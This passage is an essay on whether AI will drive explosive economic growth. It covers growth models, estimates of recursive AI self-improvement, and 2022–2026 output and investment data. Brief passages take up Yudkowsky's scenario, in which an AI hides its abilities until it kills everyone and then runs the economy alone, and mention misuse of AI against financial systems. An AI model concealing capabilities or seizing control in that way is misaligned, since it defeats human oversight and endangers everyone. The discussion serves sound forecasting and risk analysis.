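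These results depend on an estimate of how many tasks firms have automated, which no statistical office publishes. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated at different dates. The tool estimated that about a third of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to start by automating the tasks where labour is expensive.

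The result depends heavily on the measured automation rate. When Jones and Tonetti halve that rate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, too small to show that automation drove growth. Lowering σ to 0.1 weakens the result less, reducing the minimum share of growth lost by freezing automation from 87 to 57 percent.

### Simulated growth to 2040 and beyond

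To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output pays for research and research improves machines. In their slow scenario, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had across American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Total output grows about a percentage point faster than income per person because the model's population grows by 1 percent a year.

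The fast scenario assumes that machines have the same 9.5-point advantage across the whole economy that they have had in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. American income per person has grown much more slowly than 4 percent a year since 2020, so the scenario's forecast for its first few years was wrong.

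Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed between versions. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they used a σ of 0.5 and projected output only 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above in 2060. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of their February talk, they expected infinite income to take about two centuries even if machines eventually did everything. By May, Jones was presenting a slow path, on which growth rises from 2.0 to 3.0 percent, and a fast path called "Moore's Law Everywhere", on which it reaches 13.0 percent. The blog Bayesian Investor, discussing a later version with a σ of 0.2, dates the 13 percent to 2040.

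Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number called Φ, which measures how strongly a gain in output leads to further gains. Growth settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. For the March model it is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43*x*)/3

where *x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The break-even value of *x* is 1.75, and the estimate for American business is 1.7. In the full calibration, Φ is 0.95, and growth in income per person eventually approaches 19 percent a year, fast enough to double income in four years. A tiny change in the estimated automation rate could thus turn very fast growth into an explosion. In January, with a higher σ, Φ was 1.40 and the central case did explode. The long-run result is fragile, but the next few decades look similar in all the slow versions.

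### A long flat stretch and a late rise

In the slow scenario, growth would stay within its ordinary range for at least the next 50 years. Jones and Tonetti ran this scenario with three endings: machines take over every task, people keep a few tasks permanently, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so decades of output data would not be enough to tell which ending was coming. After that, growth explodes in the first case, while in the second it eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks.

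When growth speeds up depends on how automation proceeds. If firms automate 2 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, they automate fewer tasks each year, and the boost to growth stays about constant. This helps explain how growth could stay steady through a century of automation. If firms instead automate the same number of tasks each year, the boost gets larger because fewer human tasks remain to limit output.

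In a simple example using the software formula with σ at 0.3, AI takes over tasks worth 2 percent of the original economy each year and does them with unlimited productivity, while everything else contributes 3 percent growth. Total growth is 3.9 percent in the first year and stays below 5 percent for 28 years, although half the economy is automated after 25. Most of the economic change comes in the last five of the 50 years. Growth rises from 7 percent in year 40 to 11 percent in year 45 and 39 percent in year 49, and output has no limit once AI takes over the last tasks in year 50.

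This path just passes the four-year test, because output grows 2.07-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. With σ at 0.2, output grows only 1.66-fold and the path fails, because stronger bottlenecks make the rise later and sharper. Displaced workers stay idle in this example, but if they all moved into the remaining human tasks, growth would rise earlier and the path would pass at either value of σ.

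Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario also supports Christiano's view. In their simplified version, each doubling of income takes about half as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling comes well before a one-year doubling.

If some tasks always need people, a late explosion may never happen. With σ at 0.3, unlimited productivity in 95 percent of the economy multiplies output by only 3.6. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 6.6 percentage points to yearly growth, which is very high by modern standards, but the remaining 5 percent would then bring growth back down.

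### Objections to the pace of automation

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks automation will come much sooner than Jones and Tonetti suggest. Their examples of work that people may keep for several decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. He predicts that AI will beat human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show a recent change in what AI can do.

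He is right that a low σ would matter little for human labour once machines could do all the necessary work. But his evidence, such as the rising length of the tasks that AI can complete in tests by the research group METR, is mostly about cognitive work, and he simply claims that the trend extends to physical work. He also expects other constraints, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. His forecast would hold only if those limited growth much less than labour does now.

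Jones uses past cases to argue for a slower pace. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. These cases show that automating a whole job takes longer than automating its most obvious task. They are weaker evidence about AI that can also learn the job's other tasks.

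In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes the economist's model itself. He was responding to the earlier version, which projected a 4 percent gain by 2040. He objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. This is a good objection, but companies had the same incentive in the past, and the historical automation rate already reflects it. The objection therefore succeeds only if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at bottlenecks.

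Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper, so a digital worker is in effect a very good machine. The disagreement is therefore again about how soon such machines will exist for the last tasks. Coey adds that the model treats AI research like any other research, so it cannot represent AI that mainly improves itself. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

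Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by treating their two scenarios as extremes and expecting a mixture of them. Bayesian Investor's forecast lies well outside that range. The dispute is about AI's economic effects as well as how quickly AI will improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

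Yudkowsky could explain flat output better with weak links than with regulation, because a missing skill or an energy shortage would hold back even a country with permissive laws. Jones also warns that weak links can delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. In his example, someone uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The AI would not need to be good at most other work.

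Yudkowsky's scenario requires more than this. An AI that kills everyone and then continues alone must be able to do, or quickly learn, every task it still needs, including running mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI with those abilities could also remove most of the weak links in the human economy. For growth to stay on trend until the AI acts, it would have to gain the last of those abilities shortly beforehand or keep them hidden.

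## Growth models in which the growth rate itself rises

Economists have built many models around a feedback loop between output and research, including Jones and Tonetti's. As long as production and research need people, growth usually stays steady, because richer countries don't have more children. If machines can replace people, nearly the same equations can produce growth above 30 percent a year. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how gradually growth would rise before a transition, and in these models the rise takes anywhere from decades to no time at all.

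### Why standard models give steady growth

Davidson found that most economists who forecast world output to 2100 choose growth rates for labour and technology in advance. Machines alone can't sustain growth in these forecasts, because another machine adds very little once each worker has all the machines they can run.

That approach doesn't explain why technology grows at a steady rate. Charles Jones offered an explanation in 1995, after rejecting the theories in which more researchers meant permanently faster growth:

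d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^*a* × *A*^*f*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent *a* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *f* describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and it is negative if they make new ones harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ × *L*^*a* × *A*^(*f* − 1). If *f* is below 1, a larger number of researchers pushes this rate up and a higher level of technology pulls it down. When the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the two effects cancel at

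growth rate = *a* × *n*/(1 − *f*)

With *a* at 1, *f* at −2 and *n* at 3 percent, technology grows by 1 percent a year. If it grew faster, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than the number of researchers, and growth would fall back to 1 percent. These values are realistic for a whole economy, since they make the ratio *a*/(1 − *f*) equal to one-third, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States.

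Steady growth therefore needs a steadily growing number of researchers. If that number stops rising, growth in the example falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent after 33 years and to 0.25 percent after a century. Davidson thinks such stagnation is highly plausible as population growth slows.

### Machines that replace workers

Now suppose that machines can do every job. Output, *Y*, then depends on the number of machines, *K*, and on how much each one produces, which is the new meaning of *A*:

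*Y* = *A* × *K*

Returns no longer diminish, because a new machine doesn't have to wait for a worker to run it. If people invest a share *s* of output,

growth rate of *K* = *s* × *A* − depreciation

With *s* at 0.25, *A* at 0.4 and depreciation of 5 percent a year, the economy grows by 5 percent a year. If *A* doubles, growth triples to 15 percent, because depreciation stays at 5 percent. Growth reaches Davidson's threshold of 30 percent when *A* is 1.4.

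This economy grows quickly without accelerating as long as *A* stays constant. In the revised version of their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presents an early model of the change. At first, computers are expensive and do only the jobs where they have the largest advantage. They make people more productive at everything else, so wages rise. Later, computers become cheap enough to do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to between 40 and 45 percent.

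Hanson's model takes the pace of technology as given, which makes the result conservative. Hanson (1998) explained on a mailing list that models in which the economy produces its own technology allow more variation in growth rates, and that economists agree less about how to build them.

At 45 percent annual growth, output doubles every 1.9 years, so it never doubles within a single year. Growth could therefore jump overnight from 4.3 to 45 percent, with no earlier sign in the statistics, and still pass Christiano's four-year test. Christiano would then win by his own criterion even though Yudkowsky was right about the trend.

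Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap a digital worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30 percent, assuming that technology otherwise stands still:

cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, which satisfies the condition if people invest at least 20 percent of output. At that price, $1 trillion buys 67 million digital workers, about 40 percent as many as the American labour force. This assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and that software can match its efficiency. If a digital worker needed ten times as much computing, people would have to invest their entire output. The estimate also excludes robot bodies, which many jobs would require.

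If people invest 20 percent of output and depreciation is negligible, rearranging their condition gives growth of about 6 percent when a digital worker costs $150,000, 13 percent at $50,000 and 30 percent at $15,000. Above-trend growth therefore lasts about as long as the cost takes to fall tenfold, which is six and a half years if the cost falls by 30 percent a year and about two years if it falls by two-thirds a year.

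### When machines also do the research

Machines that do research make *A* rise as well. Suppose output is *A* × *K*^β, where β is below 1 if production also needs land or other things that people can't build. Adding 1 percent more machines raises output directly by β percent. The extra machines also do more research, which eventually raises technology by about *a*/(1 − *f*) percent. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

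β + *a*/(1 − *f*) > 1

When this holds, output rises by a larger percentage than the number of machines, so there is more to invest per machine and growth speeds up. With the American estimate of 0.32, β must be above 0.68. Things that people can't build would have to account for about a third of production to prevent an explosion. The formula assumes that their share stays constant, but if they are weak links, their share rises, and growth could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

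Growth can take decades to accelerate even in a model where output eventually becomes infinite. In the machine economy with *A* at 0.4, β at 1 and *f* at −2, if technology improves by 1 percent in the first year, output growth starts at about 6 percent. It reaches 10 percent after 20 years and 30 percent after 46, and output becomes infinite after a little over 60. If *A* starts at 0.8 instead, growth reaches 30 percent after about 13 years.

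Davidson found that many models built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. His historical comparison also suggests that growth would speed up over a long period first. World growth first passed 0.03 percent in about 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so a naive extrapolation puts 30 percent a few decades away. But the first interval lasted about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have lasted about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. On Davidson's account, it didn't because falling birth rates had broken the loop in which more output led to more people and more people to more ideas, so the date at which growth speeds up again depends on when AI can replace workers.

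*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) considers a machine that improves itself. The outcome depends on a single parameter, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains. Growth fades to zero if each gain in capability is harder to achieve than the last, but if returns increase, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

In the model, the date at which capability becomes infinite depends on how strongly the growth rate rises with capability. If capability is tripling each year and its growth rate rises with the square root of capability, it becomes infinite in less than two years. If the growth rate rises only with the tenth root, it takes nine years. World output need not follow either schedule, because weak links can hold growth back, as Aghion and colleagues emphasise.

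Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date. For example, if d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, the number of digits in *A* grows exponentially. He adds that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If a generation always takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, however large each improvement is.

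### Automating AI research

Recent models focus on AI research because it could be the first kind of research to be automated. They often hold the stock of chips fixed and let software improve. If an AI system becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Replacing *L* with efficiency in Jones's equation gives an explosion only if *a*/(1 − *f*) is above 1. This ratio is 0.32 for the American economy, so it would have to be about three times as high for AI research to produce an explosion.

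Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that AI research is close to that level. The efficiency of AI training methods and the resources that companies put into research have both been roughly tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1. But more efficient training does not translate one-for-one into more research effort, so they multiply three quantities:

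returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. On this scale the first quantity is 1 and the third is about 6.5. The loop can then sustain an acceleration without more people or computing if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 percent.

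The measured figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Studies in early 2025 found no clear gain in productivity, but engineers at Anthropic have reported that a recent Claude model makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. That gives the loop somewhat more than half the strength it needs to reach the threshold, which would take a roughly tenfold gain.

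Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and other estimates they cite would change the answer. One estimate, that efficiency improves tenfold each year, would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the reported gain already exceeds. But the engineers probably overestimate their gain, and people's work is only part of research. If that part is a third, as an older estimate of salary costs suggests, a fourfold gain in it adds only about 3 percent a point. The loop is therefore probably too weak to reach the threshold today, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

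*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Weak links don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In an earlier essay, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought considered each loop on its own and thought software was the least likely to sustain an acceleration and chip production the most likely.

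Six years leaves little time for a gradual boom. If world output followed a single smooth curve from 3 percent growth to infinity in six years, it would grow by 3.3, 4.0, 5.2, 7.4 and 13.1 percent in the first five years. The first three rates are within the range of the past 60 years. Output would rise by only a third in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so this path would fail Christiano's test. The simulation has several sectors, so it need not follow such a curve, but a short enough explosion supports Yudkowsky's view even if it is smooth.

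Output might respond even later than that. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could speed up AI research with narrow capabilities alone. It might become superhuman at writing efficient code, where a computer can check the result at once, but remain limited in messier work by a shortage of data. Output would then stay near its trend even as AI progress accelerated. Of these possibilities, this one is closest to Yudkowsky's scenario, although the AI would still have to turn its research skill into broad ability before it could manage without people.

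*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the common modelling assumption that a large number of weak AI researchers is equivalent to a few strong ones. This assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI can't do some essential task, running more copies won't get that task done.

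### How long the rise would take

The table shows how long growth takes to rise from 6 percent, about twice the present rate, to 30 percent on several of these paths.

| Path | Years from 6 to 30 percent growth | Four-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do all work and research, *A* starts at 0.4, *f* is −2 | 46 | Passes |
| Digital workers get 30 percent cheaper each year | 6.5 | Passes |
| Digital workers get two-thirds cheaper each year | 2 | Fails |
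| Smooth curve to infinite output in six years | 2.4 | Fails |
| Hanson's growth rates with an overnight switch | 0 | Passes |

The rows for digital workers assume that growth responds immediately to each fall in cost. Construction delays would postpone the rise in growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce the eventual growth rate only slightly.

The growth rate rises for longest when all research is assumed to be as hard as research in the American economy has been, and for a short time when AI itself improves rapidly. A forecaster who expects a long boom needs a reason to think that AI will improve slowly once it can do most work, or that it will become economically useful long before then.

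### Limits on explosive growth

Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years would raise output nearly 14-fold. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* objects that this would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. People will not eat 14 times as much, but they might spend the extra income on better medicine or on products that don't exist yet, and much of the output could be new machines. Still, a long explosion would need demand to shift towards things that machines can supply cheaply. If people mostly want well-located land or human company, measured growth will slow.

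The supply of machines could also run short. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year would be hard with current technology. The commenter still expected fast industrial growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from diverting money and factories from other uses, which can't continue indefinitely. If an industry spent $1 trillion a year on computing and tripled its spending annually, it would be spending $81 trillion after four years, more than two-thirds of present world output. Spending growth would have to slow unless the economy grew faster.

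Energy limits growth less than it first appears to. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 17 years to equal one percent of that sunlight. But power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and this could easily delay a boom for longer than some of the rises in the table last.

Experiments take time no matter how quickly machines think. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, six of which are spent waiting for trial results. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, development would still take six years. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development.

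*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies computing for experiments and data for training as possible limits on AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other preliminary work. They also cite evidence that many improved algorithms work best in very large models. If that continues, even a much better algorithm may be of little use until companies have enough chips to run it at full scale.

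The rules on housing and medicine that Yudkowsky cites limit what AI adds to output, whereas restrictions on data centres limit the improvement of AI itself. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Such opposition may well keep growth flat, but it also postpones the sudden transition. Erdil and Besiroglu think only lasting coordination between governments could prevent explosive growth altogether, since AI is valuable and the cost of training it keeps falling.

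Jones's equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which slows growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If *a* is 1, *f* is −2 and research effort would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, fitting that century of progress into exactly ten years requires research effort to jump tenfold and then grow by about 34 percent a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people, so AI could supply the effort if research required only thinking.

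More effort may also go into smaller ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between safe improvements and radical inventions. In the model, AI makes radical inventions easier but also helps rivals replace them sooner, which reduces the reward for making them. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies can turn back to small improvements. Technology may still advance faster because those improvements arrive more often, but in some simulations it advances more slowly.

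## Output, investment and productivity since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so 2023 was the first full year in which ordinary firms and households used general-purpose AI. Since then, world and American growth have stayed near their usual rates, while spending on AI has risen sharply.

### World and American growth

The figures below come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. The exceptions are world growth at purchasing-power weights in 2025 and 2026, and American growth in 2026, which come from the October forecast described in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

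| Real growth, percent | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, purchasing-power weights | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| World, market exchange rates | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| United States | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Growth in each of these years was within the earlier range. World growth ranged from about zero to 5.5 percent in 2000–2019 and averaged 3.7 percent, which no year since 2022 has reached. American growth has stayed below its 2018 rate of 3.0 percent.

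The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects June 2026 press release* (2026) puts world growth at 2.9 percent in 2025 and 2.5 percent in 2026, which would be the lowest rate since the pandemic began. The Bank attributes the slowdown to the war in the Middle East. Its growth table (World Bank, 2026) weights countries at market exchange rates, which helps explain why its figures differ from the IMF's headline rate. In January the Bank expected the 2020s to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s, according to Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026*.

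Quarterly US figures look stronger. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. The rates for the first two quarters were 2.5 and 2.2 percent, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026), and the average for the three quarters is 3.0 percent.

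Growth in the third quarter of 2025 was also first estimated at 4.3 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years*, but growth for 2025 was about 2.1 percent. The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 has better support because gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by what people and firms earn, rose 4.4 percent, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). A year earlier it had risen only 2.4 percent. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), the chief US economist at Oxford Economics credits the "rampant AI boom" for part of the strength.

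AI investment is raising world growth in 2026 while the energy shock is lowering it, and data revisions can obscure small effects of either. For example, the IMF estimated 2023 world growth at 3.5 percent in October 2025 and at 3.3 percent six months later.

### The series that moved

OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times reported that it was above $40 billion by August 2026, and in late September Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Reuters, also relying on a source, reported that annualised revenue at OpenAI's rival Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

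Even on the lower figure for OpenAI, the two companies together take in about $105 billion a year. That is 0.09 percent of world output, so tripling it would not change world growth much.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Most of the increase is for AI data centres, though these companies also spend on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers.

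Firms' use of AI has grown more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Surveys from before late 2025 gave much lower shares, but part of the apparent jump is due to the Census Bureau broadening its question at that time.

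McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

### What AI investment adds after imports

Investment counts towards output in the year when a firm makes it, whether or not it ever earns a return. A data centre that stands idle raises GDP as much as a busy one while the builders are at work. But it raises the output of the country that makes the equipment, which is often not the country that buys it. The accounting identity is

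GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so American GDP rises by $30 million. Imports are subtracted only because investment includes the servers, which were not made in America.

That subtraction was large in the second quarter of 2026. Financial Express reports that consumers contributed 2.5 percentage points to growth, investment 0.8 and exports 0.5, a total of 3.8. Growth was only 2.2 percent, so imports and a slight fall in government spending subtracted about 1.6 points. In the third quarter, household spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, well above output growth. AI equipment is only part of what Americans import, so these gaps alone don't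 measure its effect.

Published estimates for 2025 vary widely, mainly because some leave out the subtraction:

- Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of the year, before subtracting imports.
- Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the contribution of AI-related investment at just under one percentage point in the first three quarters, or 39 percent of growth, again before imports.
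- The research firm MRB Partners estimated 0.4 to 0.5 points after imports for the same three quarters.
- Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution for the year at basically zero after imports.

Furman's share is so high partly because total growth was low. Firms rushed to import goods before new tariffs early in 2025, which depressed GDP and raised the share of growth that came from any expanding component. His figure also covers all computers and software. In the third quarter, when investment in data centres reached a record, information-processing equipment contributed only 0.16 percentage points of the 4.3 percent GDP growth, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GDP increased 4.3% in Q3* (2025). That figure, too, is calculated before subtracting imports.

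The best estimate of AI investment's direct effect on American growth in 2025 is therefore between zero and half a percentage point. The IMF is closer to the lower end, because it expects the large share of AI investment spent on imports to offset the boost to growth. If the effect was half a point, growth without AI investment would have been about 1.6 percent, the same as the American average for 2008–2017. Half a point is probably too high, because some of the money, workers and electricity would otherwise have gone to other projects.

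Imports cancel out in world output because one country's imports are another's exports. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, grew by 1.1 percent in 2023, 5.3 percent in 2024 and 8.7 percent in 2025, according to the IMF's April figures. But Taiwan produces less than 1 percent of world output, so even 8.7 percent growth barely raises the total. The IMF also raised its forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for AI equipment, according to The Korea Times.

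The four American companies plan to spend about $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. The increase equals 0.27 percent of world output, or roughly a tenth of world growth at market exchange rates. This figure excludes other companies' spending but includes projects unrelated to AI and any increase in chip prices. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent $725 billion in 2027, the same as planned for 2026, their spending would contribute nothing to growth that year. A cut would reduce growth, and the IMF lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to the world economy.

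### Labour productivity and the J-curve

If AI makes workers more productive, output per hour should eventually rise faster. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that output per hour fell in 2022, then grew by about 2 percent in 2023, nearly 3 percent in 2024 and a little over 2 percent in 2025. Those growth rates are higher than the 1.5 percent a year of 2007–2019 but no higher than those of the decade after 1995, when firms were adopting computers and the internet. The improvement began when few firms made much use of AI, so recovery from the pandemic and cautious hiring probably explain much of it.

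In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a reason for productivity gains to come late. A firm that adopts a new general-purpose technology has to pay upfront to redesign its work, retrain its staff and clean up its data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this, but they mostly don't count the result, a better-organised firm, as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to reorganising the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten workers are building something valuable. Two years later they return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low point, but the real improvement over the old way of working is 15 percent. Plotted over time, measured productivity follows a J-shaped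 curve.

For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed, a gap that had built up over decades.

Flat data alone can't show that a J-curve is under way, because a useless technology would also produce the curve's early phase. But the amount of growth a J-curve could hide is limited. American output is about $31 trillion, so to hide one percentage point of growth, firms' unrecorded investment would have to rise by about $300 billion in a year. To hide a point a year for three years, it would have to reach about $900 billion a year. Firms may well be spending enough on reorganisation to hide a few tenths of a point, but the J-curve can't plausibly hide growth of 6 or 10 percent.

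### Free services, falling prices and work inside laboratories

Output statistics also miss benefits that people don't pay for. If someone stops paying a translator $200 and uses a free chatbot, measured output falls by $200 until they spend the money on something else, even if the translation is as good. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and used the answers to estimate that it was worth $97 billion to users in 2024, about 0.3 percent of American output. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because output counts what people pay, and people would pay far more than they do now for some things, such as tap water.

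Falling prices also make it hard to measure growth in real AI output. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that the cost of providing a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. If a firm buys twelve times as much AI work at a tenth of the price, its spending rises by 20 percent. Statisticians recover the twelvefold increase only if their price index follows the fall in price, which is hard when the product keeps changing.

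The American estimate for the third quarter of 2026 depended on this kind of adjustment. The bureau raised its estimate of growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and The Rio Times reports that software led the revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices. If software cost 5 percent less than statisticians had thought, the same spending bought 5.3 percent more of it, so the estimate of real investment rises even though actual purchases haven't changed.

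A wrong price for AI services distorts GDP less when firms use up those services in production. A law firm's payment to an AI company is a cost of producing legal advice, and GDP counts only the final advice. Gross output, which also counts sales between firms, grew at an annual rate of 5.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as fast as GDP. A boom in business purchases of AI could produce this gap, although a single quarter is weak evidence. The information industry, which includes software and data processing, added 0.52 percentage points to GDP growth in the same quarter. Since the industry makes up 5 or 6 percent of the economy, this implies it grew at an annual rate of about 9 percent.

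For Yudkowsky's scenario, the largest gap in GDP statistics is work inside AI laboratories. When a company produces research and software for its own use, statisticians generally value them at the cost of producing them. If AI lets the same engineers do four times as much research, as engineers at Anthropic have reported, recorded output need not rise until the company sells something better. A laboratory could make rapid progress on AI with almost no effect on measured GDP. Its hiring, electricity use and chip purchases would be easier to see.

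### More code and few extra releases

Software is a good place to look for early gains because AI is unusually good at writing code and new apps don't need a regulator's approval. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

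A weak-link formula can reproduce the first two numbers. If AI multiplies productivity by λ in a share *s* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, *Thoughts by a non-economist* gives the overall multiple as

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/λ)

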